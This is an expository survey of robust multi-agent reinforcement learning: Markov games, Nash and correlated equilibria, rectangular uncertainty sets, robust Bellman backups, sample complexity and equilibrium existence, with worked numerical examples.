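# Robust multi-agent reinforcement learning under uncertain dynamics: what is proved and what has been tested

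## Markov games and the effect of small changes in dynamics

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents, such as cars on a road or players in a board game, may cooperate, compete or do some of each. Trial and error in the real world is slow and sometimes dangerous, so developers often train agents in a simulator and then deploy the learned policies. No simulator is exact, and a policy that works in one can do badly outside it, which is known as the sim-to-real gap. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020) studied the multi-agent version of this problem in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* because it is common in autonomous-car racing.

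Robust multi-agent reinforcement learning tries to guarantee such agents a minimum expected return across a set of environments. A designer chooses this set around the simulator, and each agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected return over the set, given the other agents' policies. Theorists have proved many results about when stable combinations of such policies exist and how much data an algorithm needs to find them. There is much less evidence on how well these algorithms perform in realistic tasks.

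### The model

The theory starts from the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which has m agents and S possible states. The game lasts H steps, and H is called the horizon. At each step, every agent i sees the current state s and picks one of its A_i actions. These choices form the joint action a. Agent i then receives a reward r_i(s, a), and the environment draws the next state s′ from a probability distribution P(· | s, a). These distributions, one for every state and joint action, are the game's transition probabilities, or dynamics, and may differ from step to step. The model reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of ordinary reinforcement learning, when there is only one agent, and to a payoff matrix when there is only one state and one step.

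Ten agents with four actions each have 4¹⁰ joint actions, a little over a million. The dynamics specify a distribution over next states for each joint action in every state.

A policy π_i gives the probabilities with which agent i picks its actions in each state and at each step. Most of the theory covers only Markov policies, which depend on the current state and step but not on earlier history. A joint policy π specifies how all the agents act. Its value to agent i, V_i(s; π, P), is the total reward that agent i expects from the first step to the last when play starts in state s, all agents follow π and the dynamics are P. Agent i controls only π_i, so its best policy, called a best response, depends on what the other agents do. This is why the goal of learning in a Markov game is usually an equilibrium.

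### Three kinds of equilibrium

The three equilibrium concepts in this literature are easiest to understand using a payoff matrix. Let x(a) be the probability of joint action a, u_i(a) be agent i's payoff, and a_−i be the actions of all agents except i.

In a Nash equilibrium the agents randomise independently, and none of them can gain by switching to another action b_i while the rest stay put:

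Σ_a x(a) u_i(a) ≥ Σ_a x(a) u_i(b_i, a_−i), for every agent i and every action b_i.

A correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, drops the independence. A mediator draws a joint action from x, which all the agents know, and privately recommends to each agent its own part. No agent that has heard its recommendation a_i should gain by playing something else:

Σ x(a_i, a_−i) [u_i(a_i, a_−i) − u_i(b_i, a_−i)] ≥ 0, summing over a_−i, for every i, a_i and b_i.

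Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial weakened the condition in 1978. Their coarse correlated equilibrium keeps the mediator but has to satisfy only the first inequality, the one written for Nash equilibrium. As Seven (2026) explains in *Correlated optimin*, an agent must now decide, before it hears the recommendation, whether to opt out and commit to a fixed action.

A game from Celli, Coniglio and Gatti (2019), in *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games*, separates all three. With their parameter k set to 3, the payoffs (row agent first) are:

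| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 0 | −9, 0 | −9, 1 |
| Down | −9, 0 | 1, 0 | −9, −1 |

Down–Middle is a Nash equilibrium because the row agent would fall from 1 to −9 by switching and the column agent would gain nothing. Up–Right is also a Nash equilibrium, although a bad one for the row agent, which gets −9 in either row. If a mediator tosses a fair coin to choose between these two cells and recommends the corresponding action to each agent, each can infer the other's action from its own recommendation. Neither gains by switching, so this is a correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because agents randomising independently would sometimes play Up–Middle or Down–Right.

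If the coin instead decides between Up–Left and Down–Middle, the row agent averages 2 and the column agent 0. If the column agent commits to Right, it gets 1 half the time and −1 the other half, so it gains nothing, and the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But once it hears "Left", it knows that the row agent is playing Up and that Right would give it 1, so the arrangement is not a correlated equilibrium. The total payoff here is 2, compared with 1 in the best correlated equilibrium, and Celli and colleagues show that this gap grows without limit as k does. The example needs the third column because, when each agent has only two actions, committing to one changes play only when the mediator recommends the other, and the two conditions coincide. *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (2013) uses this fact in one of its constructions.

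In a Markov game, values take the place of payoffs and a deviation is a whole policy. A joint policy π is a coarse correlated equilibrium if

V_i(s; π, P) ≥ max over π′_i of V_i(s; π′_i × π_−i, P), for every agent i and starting state s,

and a Nash equilibrium if, in addition, the agents randomise independently. For a correlated equilibrium the deviations are rules that swap each recommended action for another, possibly a different one in each state and at each step. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one. The weaker concepts matter because algorithms can compute them in games where Nash equilibria are out of reach.

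P appears on both sides of that inequality, so changing the dynamics changes both the value of following π and the value of deviating from it, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### A fishing game with a threshold

*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-agent example to show how large an effect a small change in dynamics can have. In each round, a fisherman chooses between legal and illegal fishing, and a police officer chooses whether to patrol. The state is the number of times the fisherman has been punished, from 0 to 100, and at 100 he loses his licence. Illegal fishing raises the count by one with probability p, and legal fishing leaves it unchanged.

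A punishment costs the fisherman 20, getting away with illegal fishing costs him nothing, and legal fishing costs him 1 per round. The officer gets 1 for staying in. A patrol brings the officer nothing if the fishing is legal. If it is illegal, a patrol pays 1 in a round with a punishment and 3 in a round without one. Averaging over the chance of punishment gives these expected rewards per round, fisherman first:

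| | No patrol | Patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Legal fishing | −1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Illegal fishing | −20p, 1 | −20p, 3 − 2p |

The pay scheme is odd (the officer does best when the fisherman breaks the law and escapes), and a patrol has no effect on p. The fisherman's expected payoff per round is −1 if he fishes legally and −20p if he fishes illegally, and the two are equal at p = 0.05. In city A, where p = 0.049, illegal fishing gives him −0.98, so he fishes illegally and the officer's best response is to patrol. In city B, where p = 0.051, illegal fishing would give him −1.02, so he fishes legally and the officer stays in. Each city has one Nash equilibrium, and both players act differently in the two cities although the transition probabilities differ by only 0.002. Over a long enough horizon, the fisherman in city A is certain to lose his licence, after about 2,000 rounds on average, while the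 fisherman in city B is never punished.

Almost all of the officer's loss comes from the fisherman's change of behaviour. If both agents keep their city A policies and only p moves, from 0.049 to 0.051, the direct effect is small: the fisherman's expected reward per round falls from −0.98 to −1.02 and the officer's from 2.902 to 2.898. The fisherman then switches to legal fishing and gains 0.02, while the officer, still on patrol, drops from 2.898 to 0. When the officer responds by stopping patrols, the officer's reward recovers to 1.

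A single agent cannot suffer this kind of loss. Its best action may also change at a threshold, but the two actions are worth the same to it there, so its best achievable return changes smoothly with the dynamics. The fisherman's return, for example, goes from −0.98 to −1. In a game, when one agent switches between actions that are worth the same to it, another agent's return can drop sharply.

The example proves less than the contrast between a lost licence and a clean record might suggest. If the two agents carried their city A policies into city B and never adapted, it would make little difference to either, since the fisherman would forgo only 0.02 per round. The damage appears when agents keep learning after deployment, or when a designer relies on the specific outcome the simulator predicted. Losing the licence also doesn't reduce the fisherman's expected rewards in this model, because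 they are the same at state 100 as everywhere else. For the same reason, p matters only through the expected reward of the current round, not through the value of future states. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this. They present the game as an illustration of environmental uncertainty in general, outside the class of games their theorems cover, in which the rewards are known and only the transitions are uncertain.

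In the robust version of the game, each agent plans for the worst p within 0.005 of the local value. The fisherman's worst case is p = 0.054 in city A, which makes illegal fishing cost 1.08 per round, and p = 0.056 in city B, which makes it cost 1.12. Both costs exceed 1, so in both cities he fishes legally and the officer stays in. The two cities therefore have the same robust equilibrium.

This consistency can lower both agents' returns. In city A, if p really is 0.049, the fisherman gives up 0.02 per round, and the officer gets 1 instead of the 2.902 from the ordinary equilibrium. There is also still a threshold. The robust fisherman switches where p + 0.005 equals 0.05, at a local value of 0.045, so two cities at 0.044 and 0.046 would again have opposite equilibria, even though both are robust. Robustness secures each agent's worst-case return for a given set of models, but the equilibrium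 remains sensitive to where the designer centres that set.

### Robust Markov games and their origin

The general model replaces the interval around p with a set of transition models. The training environment supplies the nominal model. Each agent i has an uncertainty set around the nominal model, containing the transition models it wants protection against, and a radius σ_i fixes the size of that set. In a robust Markov game, each agent judges a joint policy by its worst expected return over its own uncertainty set. A joint policy is a robust equilibrium if no agent can raise its worst-case return by deviating alone, and it comes in the same Nash, correlated and coarse correlated versions as before. The theorems also require a measure of distance between models and a condition called rectangularity, which allows the worst case to be found separately for each state.

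A common way to picture the model is to add an imaginary opponent, "nature", that picks the worst dynamics for each agent. Because the worst dynamics can differ between agents, Shi and colleagues count one adversary per agent, which turns a game of m agents into one of 2m. The agents' worst cases therefore need not come from the same model. In the fishing game they do, because a high p is bad for both agents. In a game where one agent's gain is the other's loss, each agent may plan for a different model, and their worst-case values then no longer sum to zero.

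Robust Markov games draw on two lines of research. The first began in 1953, when Lloyd Shapley introduced Markov games, which he called stochastic games, for two players with opposed interests. In 1964, A. M. Fink extended the existence of equilibria to any number of players with arbitrary interests. The second line of research concerns a single decision-maker who does not trust the estimated transition probabilities, a problem known as a robust Markov decision process. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to compute policies with the best worst-case return for this problem.

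Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011) combined the two lines of work in *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control*. They observed that once the other players' strategies are fixed, each player in a stochastic game faces a Markov decision process, whose best solution can be sensitive to errors in the data. John Harsanyi's older approach to games with unknown data requires a prior probability distribution over the unknowns. Kardeş and colleagues required only a range, arguing that people who must rely on judgement may find ranges easier to supply than probabilities. They proved that an equilibrium exists and computed equilibria for a small network problem, in which a service provider sets the speed of a server and a router controls the flow of arriving data packets. The game had 30 states, with two actions per player in each state, and a general-purpose solver took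 up to four minutes.

Nine years later Zhang and colleagues brought the model into reinforcement learning, where the agents have to learn from experience. Their definition of the game allows both rewards and transitions to be uncertain, but for simplicity their algorithms treat only the rewards as uncertain and assume that the transition probabilities are exactly right. They expected the approach to extend to uncertain transitions. Their experiments use standard multi-agent benchmarks but do not test robustness to changed dynamics.

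### Other things that can go wrong

"Robust" has several meanings in multi-agent learning, and results for one do not automatically carry over to the others. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates uncertainty about observations, actions and the environment. With noisy or manipulated observations, the state is s but the agent acts on some other ŝ. One attack in that study picks the false observation that most changes the agent's action probabilities. With faulty actions, the agent chooses one action and the environment receives another. With uncertain environment dynamics, the agents see the true state and carry out the actions they chose, but the next state follows a different distribution from the one in training.

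The distinction between the last two depends partly on how the problem is modeled. If an actuator fails at random with probability 0.1, the next-state distribution for each intended joint action changes by at most 0.1 in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). An uncertainty set of that radius therefore covers the effect on transitions, but not any effect on rewards.

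A robust equilibrium protects agent i against bad dynamics assuming the other agents follow their part of the joint policy, so a guarantee proved over transition models may not hold if even one teammate is hostile or unreliable. Kardeş and colleagues state that their players are robust to uncertainty in the data of the game, not to one another's strategies. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between their work and earlier methods for handling opponents who change their policies after training.

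### Counting samples

In practice, the agents don't know the nominal model and must estimate what they need from data. The usual measure is sample complexity, the number of observed transitions that is sufficient, or necessary, to learn an approximate equilibrium with high probability. The equilibrium gap of a joint policy is the most that any agent could gain in worst-case return by deviating alone, and an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, is a joint policy with a gap of at most ε. A typical theorem gives a number of samples that is sufficient for a gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, in terms of S, H, the numbers of actions and the radii σ_i.

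The answer depends on how the learner gets its data. The most convenient source is a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and joint action the learner chooses. The learner can then try every combination equally often, including those that ordinary play would hardly ever reach. Shi and colleagues work in this setting and call it idealistic. It still suits agents trained in software, as long as the software can start from any state.

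A learner that works from recorded data has a fixed log of past play and cannot request more samples. If the log contains no examples of what happens when one agent deviates, the learner has little basis for judging whether deviating would benefit that agent. José Blanchet and co-authors studied robust Markov games under this restriction in 2023.

The third source is live interaction, the subject of *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025). The agents gather data by playing, so they can explore, but they can reach a distant state only through a sequence of actions, and they lose reward when they play poorly while learning.

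In the standard form of all three settings, every sample comes from the nominal model. The agents never observe the other environments they must be robust to, so the algorithm has to compute the worst case from nominal data.

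## Uncertainty sets and the worst-case Bellman equation

An uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many transition models, so no algorithm can find an agent's worst-case return by trying each one. Robust methods instead use a recursion that works backwards from the last step, like the Bellman equation of ordinary reinforcement learning. The recursion is correct only if the uncertainty set has a certain structure, and that structure often forces agents to guard against environments that could not exist.

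### The robust value

Write P⁰_h(· | s, a) for the nominal model's next-state distribution at step h. Each of these distributions is one row of the model. In the standard construction, which Shi and colleagues use, agent i draws a ball around every row:

𝒰_i(h, s, a) = { q : d(q, P⁰_h(· | s, a)) ≤ σ_i }.

Here q is a distribution over next states and d is a measure of distance. Agent i's uncertainty set 𝒰_i contains every model in which each row lies in its own ball, so the rows can be chosen independently. This property is called rectangularity over state and joint action, or (s, a)-rectangularity. The name refers to an upright rectangle, where the choice of x does not limit y.

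Now fix agent i and a joint policy π, and drop both from the notation. Let V_h(s; P) be the agent's value from state s under dynamics P, counted from step h instead of the first step. The robust value is the smallest such number over the uncertainty set:

W_h(s) = min over P in 𝒰 of V_h(s; P).

### Backward induction

For a known model, the Bellman equation splits the value into the reward now and the value of the next state. Writing pu for the expected value Σ p(s′)u(s′) of a vector u under a row p, it reads

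V_h(s; P) = Σ_a π_h(a | s) [ r(s, a) + P_h(· | s, a) V_{h+1}(P) ].

The robust version replaces the expected value with the robust backup, the worst expected value over the ball around a row:

B_σ(p, u) = min of qu over all q with d(q, p) ≤ σ.

At the last step no transition matters, so W_H(s) is simply the expected reward. Suppose that the robust values are correct from step h+1 on, and that a single model P* attains the minimum from every state at once. For any model P in the uncertainty set,

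V_h(s; P) ≥ Σ_a π_h(a | s) [ r(s, a) + P_h(· | s, a) W_{h+1} ]
≥ Σ_a π_h(a | s) [ r(s, a) + B_σ(P⁰_h(· | s, a), W_{h+1}) ].

The upper line holds because no model gives less than the robust value from step h+1 on. The lower line holds because no row in a ball does worse than the worst one. It remains to find a model that reaches this bound. Take the worst row for every state and joint action at step h, and follow P* afterwards. This combined model belongs to the uncertainty set, so the bound is exact:

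W_h(s) = Σ_a π_h(a | s) [ r(s, a) + B_σ(P⁰_h(· | s, a), W_{h+1}) ].

This is the robust Bellman equation. The combined model also attains the minimum from every state at step h, so the same argument applies at step h − 1.

Rectangularity is needed only to ensure that the combined model belongs to the uncertainty set. The two inequalities hold for any uncertainty set, as long as each ball is replaced by the rows that the set allows for that state, joint action and step. But the worst rows may come from different models, and only a rectangular set is guaranteed to contain the model that combines them. For other sets, the recursion may give a value below the true worst case.

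The same argument gives the value of agent i's best response. Instead of averaging over its own action, the agent picks the best one:

W†_h(s) = max over b of Σ π_h(a_−i | s) [ r(s, (b, a_−i)) + B_σ(P⁰_h(· | s, (b, a_−i)), W†_{h+1}) ],

where the sum runs over the other agents' actions a_−i. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proves both equations in a form slightly stronger than earlier work needed. The deviating agent may use the whole history of play and still gains nothing over a deterministic Markov policy. Nature, the imaginary opponent, may wait to see the history and the current joint action before it picks a row, and that doesn't lower the values either.

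### Linking the rows of one state

A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, lets nature choose separately for each state but allows constraints between the rows of the same state. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with a small model in which an agent chooses between actions a and b in one state and has a single action in another. If the three unknown probabilities vary independently between 0.1 and 0.9, the set is (s, a)-rectangular. If b's probability must be exactly twice a's, the set is only s-rectangular. If the probability in the other state must also equal a's, the set is neither.

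Under s-rectangularity the minimum moves outside the sum over actions:

W_h(s) = min over the allowed rows at s of Σ_a π_h(a | s) [ r(s, a) + P_h(· | s, a) W_{h+1} ].

Nature now chooses all the rows of a state together, and its best choice depends on how the agents mix their actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes on the single-agent problem, gives an example. One action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. If the good state is worth 1 and the alternative 0, an agent that always takes the same action is guaranteed only 0, but one that picks its action by tossing a fair coin gets ½ on average, whatever p is. If nature could set the two rows separately, it would make both actions fail, and the guarantee would be 0 for every policy.

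So randomising can raise an agent's own guarantee under s-rectangularity, but not under (s, a)-rectangularity. As *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) notes, the worst-case transition probabilities for each action are then the same however often the agent takes it. Even under s-rectangularity, randomising helps only if nature has to choose the transition probabilities before it sees the action. Suilen and colleagues note that papers on s-rectangular models often don't state this assumption.

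In a game with (s, a)-rectangular sets, each joint action at a state has a fixed robust payoff for each agent, equal to the reward plus the backup, and these payoffs form an ordinary payoff matrix. No such matrix exists with s-rectangular sets, because an agent's worst-case payoff is no longer the average of separate payoffs for each joint action. Most of the multi-agent theory assumes (s, a)-rectangularity.

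### One physical parameter, many states

Simulators are often wrong about only a few physical quantities. A racing simulator, for example, might set the road's friction 10% too high everywhere. If the designer knows that the friction is off by the same factor everywhere, only one number is unknown. A rectangular set built around the simulator allows many other errors. The road may be slippery in one bend and dry in the next, or slippery only when the car ahead brakes. The set also treats every step separately, so the same bend can change from lap to lap.

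Grand-Clément has an example, built to prove a different point, in which the cost of this freedom is easy to calculate. Play starts in one of two states with equal probability, and only the first action counts. In state 1 the best action pays 1 − p on average. In state 2 the agent can take 0 for certain or gamble for an average of 2p − 1. The same unknown p, between 0 and 1, governs both states. An agent that gambles half the time in state 2 expects

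½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼,

whatever p is, because a high p hurts it in state 1 and helps it in state 2. The rectangular version of the problem breaks this link. Nature sets p to 1 in state 1 and to 0 in state 2, and the best guarantee falls to 0. The agent then never gambles, and with that policy its worst case is 0 even if p really is the same in both states. Rectangularity has cost it an actual ¼, not just made the calculation look gloomier.

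Treating steps separately also removes any benefit from learning during play. In the coin-toss example, suppose that p is either 0 or 1 and stays fixed. The agent can then learn which action works from one try, and Grand-Clément shows that a policy with memory beats every policy without memory. If nature may choose p again at each step, the first try gives the agent no information about the second.

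Rectangular sets suit sampling errors when an engineer estimates each row from its own batch of data, because the errors in different rows are then independent. They also suit disturbances that change from moment to moment, such as gusts of wind. But a wrong mass, friction coefficient or motor strength changes many rows together, so a rectangular set that covers the true error also includes many errors that could not occur.

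### Why theorists accept the assumption

Without some such structure, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard: nobody knows an efficient method that works on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors, based on the well-known NP-hard problem of deciding whether a graph has a tour that visits each point once. The states are the points of the graph, and the agent earns 1 whenever it is at its starting point. Nature chooses the transition probabilities, using only the graph's edges, to keep the agent away from the start for as long as possible. A further constraint links the states: the probabilities of arriving at each point must also add up to 1. Under that constraint, the average time to return cannot exceed the number of points, and nature can achieve exactly that time on every lap only if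 the graph has such a tour. Finding the worst case therefore settles whether the tour exists.

The uncertainty set in this proof is convex, so convexity alone doesn't make the problem easy. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the general problem as strongly NP-hard for both convex and non-convex sets, meaning it stays hard even when the numbers in the input are small. These results concern a single decision-maker, but they carry over to each agent's best response in a Markov game.

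With s-rectangular convex sets, robust value iteration, which applies the recursion repeatedly, approaches the optimal value efficiently. However, an exact solution can be irrational even when the data are whole numbers. Grand-Clément describes a two-state problem of this kind in which the optimal policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1. For sets with flat faces, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to decide whether the optimal discounted value reaches a given threshold, but this bound puts no useful limit on the time.

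Changing the uncertainty set largely fails to avoid the pessimism while keeping the recursion. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that only s-rectangular sets, which include the (s, a)-rectangular ones, work with the recursion for every choice of rewards. A popular alternative, r-rectangularity, builds each row of the transition matrix as a fixed mixture of r unknown distributions shared by all rows, which captures common causes much better. The recursion also works for these sets if rewards don't depend on the next state, as is usual in robust Markov games. In that case, however, every policy has the same worst-case return as it would over a larger, rectangular set, so the richer description of the uncertainty makes no difference to the policy.

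A designer who wants the uncertainty set to reflect that friction is the same everywhere therefore has to give up the Bellman equation, and with it almost every algorithm that has a guarantee. Approximate methods are still available, and a problem with only one or two unknown parameters may be small enough to check on a grid of parameter values.

### Four uncertainty sets

The distance d determines which rows nature may choose. Four sets are common in this literature. With p the nominal row, they are:

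- **Total variation (TV):** ½ Σ |q(s′) − p(s′)| ≤ σ. Nature may move up to σ of the probability from some states to others.
- **Contamination:** q = (1 − θ)p + θq′, where q′ is any distribution. The nominal row applies with probability 1 − θ and anything at all can happen otherwise.
- **Kullback–Leibler (KL):** Σ q(s′) ln(q(s′)/p(s′)) ≤ σ. This limits the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probabilities.
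- **Chi-square:** Σ (q(s′) − p(s′))²/p(s′) ≤ σ. This penalises changes more heavily for outcomes that were unlikely to begin with.

The contamination backup has a closed form. Nature controls only q′, and its best choice is to put everything on the worst state, so

B_θ(p, u) = (1 − θ)pu + θ min u.

A contamination set with fraction θ lies inside the TV ball of radius θ, because replacing a fraction θ of a distribution moves at most θ of the probability. The TV backup is therefore never higher than the contamination backup. Contamination removes the same fraction of probability from every outcome, whereas a TV adversary can remove the full θ from the best outcomes.

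KL and chi-square sets differ from the other two in what they do with impossible events. If the nominal row gives a state probability zero, any positive probability for it makes the KL or chi-square distance infinite, so nature can only reweight outcomes that the simulator already produces. TV and contamination sets let nature send play to any state in the game. The table shows the backup when the next state is worth either 1 or 0 and the radius (or θ) is 0.1:

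| Set | Good state has nominal probability 0.9 | Good state is certain |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.800 | 0.9 |
| Contamination | 0.810 | 0.9 |
| KL | 0.743 | 1 |
| Chi-square | 0.805 | 1 |

The same radius gives different levels of protection in different uncertainty sets. KL gives the most pessimistic entry in the column, but it gives no protection when the simulator is deterministic. TV still gives protection in that case, but it also allows some absurd transitions. In a driving simulator, for example, a parked car could jump with probability 0.1 into the worst crash in the state space.

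### Computing the TV backup

The TV backup has no closed form as simple as the one for contamination, but it reduces to a search over a single number. Nature's best plan is to take probability from the state with the highest value, then from the next highest, until it has moved σ in total, and to put all of it on the state with the lowest value. Suppose that three next states are worth 0, 4 and 10 and have nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so that the expected value is 5. With σ = 0.4, nature takes the whole 0.3 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one. What remains is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. (A contamination set with θ = 0.4 would give 0.6 × 5 = 3.)

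The formula follows from looking at one threshold at a time. Let y = u − min u, so that the lowest value becomes zero, and let G(τ) be the nominal probability that y exceeds τ. Nature can lower this probability by at most σ, and never below zero. Taking from the top down achieves the full reduction at every threshold at once. Since the expected value of y is the area under the curve of these probabilities,

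B_σ(p, u) = min u + ∫ max{G(τ) − σ, 0} dτ, with τ running from 0 to max y.

As τ rises, G(τ) falls. The integrand is positive up to some cutoff and zero beyond it. Integrating G(τ) − σ without the floor at zero, but only up to a level α, gives the same area if α is the cutoff and no more than that area for any other α. The area under G up to α is the expected value of y after capping it at α. This gives the dual form:

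B_σ(p, u) = min u + max over α from 0 to max y of [ Σ p(s′) min{y(s′), α} − σα ].

In the example, α = 4 gives 0.8 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, as before, while α = 10 gives 5 − 4 = 1. The function in brackets is piecewise linear, with breakpoints at the values of y, so an algorithm only has to test those values. The direct minimisation is an ordinary linear programme, so Shi and colleagues overstate its difficulty when they motivate the dual by writing that it grows exponentially harder with the number of states. The dual is still faster, since it takes little more than sorting the values.

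KL and chi-square backups have similar one-dimensional forms. The KL backup is the maximum over λ > 0 of −λ ln Σ p(s′)e^(−u(s′)/λ) − λσ. When the radius σ is small enough, the chi-square backup is pu − √(σ Var_p(u)), which is the mean of u minus √σ times its standard deviation.

### Robustness shortens the effective horizon

The integral form has a consequence that appears in nearly every sample bound for TV sets. Define the span of a vector as its largest value minus its smallest. The integrand is never more than 1 − σ, and the interval of integration is as long as the span of u, so

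min u ≤ B_σ(p, u) ≤ min u + (1 − σ) span(u)

for every row p. Whatever the agents do, the backups at different states and joint actions can differ by at most (1 − σ) span(u). Each step then adds a reward between 0 and 1, which gives

span(W_h) ≤ 1 + (1 − σ) span(W_{h+1}).

The bound is zero after the last step, so at earlier steps it is the sum 1 + (1 − σ) + (1 − σ)² + …, with at most H terms. This sum is at most min{H, 1/σ}. When agents have different radii σ_i, the agent with the smallest radius has the largest limit, D = min{H, 1/min σ_i}.

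With a horizon of 100 and no uncertainty, the values of two states can differ by as much as 100. With σ = 0.1 they differ by less than 10. Smaller differences are easier to estimate, which is why robust equilibria can need fewer samples than ordinary ones. The differences shrink because the robust objective gives less weight to the distant future. A TV adversary with σ = 0.1 can divert a tenth of the probability to the worst state at every step, so the chance of avoiding diversion for 50 steps is only 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. A radius of σ therefore acts much like a discount factor of 1 − σ, and at σ = 1 the agents ignore the future altogether.

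Contamination sets shrink the span by a factor of 1 − θ in the same way. KL and chi-square sets do not always shrink it, because when the nominal transitions are deterministic, the backup is just the value of the next state.

### Averaging before or after the worst case

In a game the other agents often randomise, so an agent can either find the worst case for each joint action and then average, or average the transitions first and then find the worst case of the result. A single agent never faces this choice. The robust Bellman equation uses the first method, and Wang uses a two-state example to show that the order matters.

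Let the two possible next states have values 0 and 1, and let σ = ½. Agent i's action is fixed, and the other agent chooses X or Y with probability ½ each. X always leads to the state with value 0, and Y always leads to the state with value 1.

- After X, the agent is already in the worst state, so the backup is 0. After Y, nature moves half the probability to the worst state, so the backup is ½. Their average is ¼.
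- Averaging the transitions first gives each state probability ½. Nature moves the half that sits on the good state, and the backup is 0.

Both calculations allow a perturbation of ½. When the worst case is computed separately for each joint action, the perturbation allowed for X has no effect, because X's outcome can't get any worse. When the worst case is computed for the average, the whole perturbation can be applied to Y.

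For TV, the average of the backups is always at least the backup of the average, because the dual form expresses the backup as a maximum of functions that are linear in p, and such a maximum is convex. With contamination the two are equal, because (1 − θ)pu + θ min u is a linear function of p plus a constant. With θ = ½, both are ¼. This equality makes contamination sets much easier to use in learning algorithms that avoid listing every joint action.

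### The fictitious uncertainty set

Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose to average first by definition. For each state and each action a_i of agent i, they average the nominal rows over what the other agents do:

P̄_h(· | s, a_i) = Σ π_h(a_−i | s, a_i) P⁰_h(· | s, (a_i, a_−i)).

The agent's uncertainty set, called fictitious, is then a ball of radius σ_i around each of these averaged rows. It is rectangular over the state and the agent's own action, and it has far fewer rows. With ten agents and four actions each, agent i has four rows per state and step instead of about a million. In the example above, agent i's robust value under this definition is 0 instead of ¼. For a fixed joint policy and the same TV radius, the fictitious robust value is never higher than the standard one, so any return guaranteed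 over the fictitious set is also guaranteed over the standard set.

Shi, Gai and colleagues motivate the fictitious set with behavioural economics. They cite experiments on games in which, by their account, people facing unpredictable opponents first average the outcome over what the others might do and then adjust it for risk. The standard set implies the opposite order, adjusting for risk at every possible joint action and then averaging. They also argue that the fictitious set is the natural extension of single-agent robust learning, since an agent that treats the other agents as part of its environment sees only its own actions and the resulting averaged transitions.

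Evidence about how people think supports using the fictitious set in models of people, but it is a much weaker reason to use it for a fleet of robots, where the set is meant to describe how the simulator may be wrong. The fictitious set describes this poorly because its centre depends on the policy, so whether it includes a particular simulator fault depends on how often the other agent plays each action. For example, the environment in which Y never leads to the good state lies within the set if the other agent mixes X and Y equally. If the other agent always plays Y, the centre moves to the good state, nature can divert only half the probability, and the same environment falls outside the set.

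Two joint policies therefore face different sets of environments, so comparing their robust values no longer shows which does better against a given list of possible errors. The definition of equilibrium also changes. Because the robust value is no longer linear in the joint policy, Shi, Gai and colleagues define their coarse correlated equilibrium by averaging robust values over a distribution of independent policies. This average is not the same as the robust value of the correlated policy. Wang therefore treats the approach as a change to the uncertainty model and aims to solve the original problem with the standard uncertainty set.

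The moving centre can make sense if the set is meant to cover deviations by the other agents. If they depart from their announced policies by at most σ_i in TV distance, the averaged row also moves by at most σ_i, so the fictitious ball covers the effect on transitions but, as with a faulty actuator, not the effect on rewards. The standard set does not offer this protection. A designer who worries about both the other agents and the physics, and doesn't want to separate the two, could reasonably prefer the fictitious set.

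## Which robust equilibria exist and which can be computed

Suppose the agents know the nominal model exactly. A finite-horizon game with the uncertainty sets of the previous section then always has a robust Nash equilibrium. Computing one can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game, even when there are only two players and their rewards are exact opposites.

### Why an equilibrium exists

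With a finite horizon and (s, a)-rectangular sets, the existence proof needs nothing beyond ordinary game theory. It works backwards from the last step, using the matrix of robust payoffs at each state:

M_i(a) = r_i(s, a) + B_{σ_i}(P⁰_h(· | s, a), W_{i,h+1}).

These payoffs form a one-shot game, and John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite one-shot game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Playing such an equilibrium at every state and step gives a robust Nash equilibrium of the whole game.

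With s-rectangular sets there is no payoff matrix, so the proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem directly. It maps each combination of mixed strategies to the set of combinations in which every agent plays a best response to the others' original strategies. An equilibrium is a combination that belongs to the set it is mapped to. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that one exists if best responses always exist, a mixture of two best responses is also a best response, and a limit of best responses is a best response to the limit of the other agents' strategies. Worst-case payoffs meet these conditions. The second holds because an agent's expected payoff under any single model is linear in its own mixed strategy, and a minimum of linear functions is concave, so a mixture of two best responses does at least as well as either.

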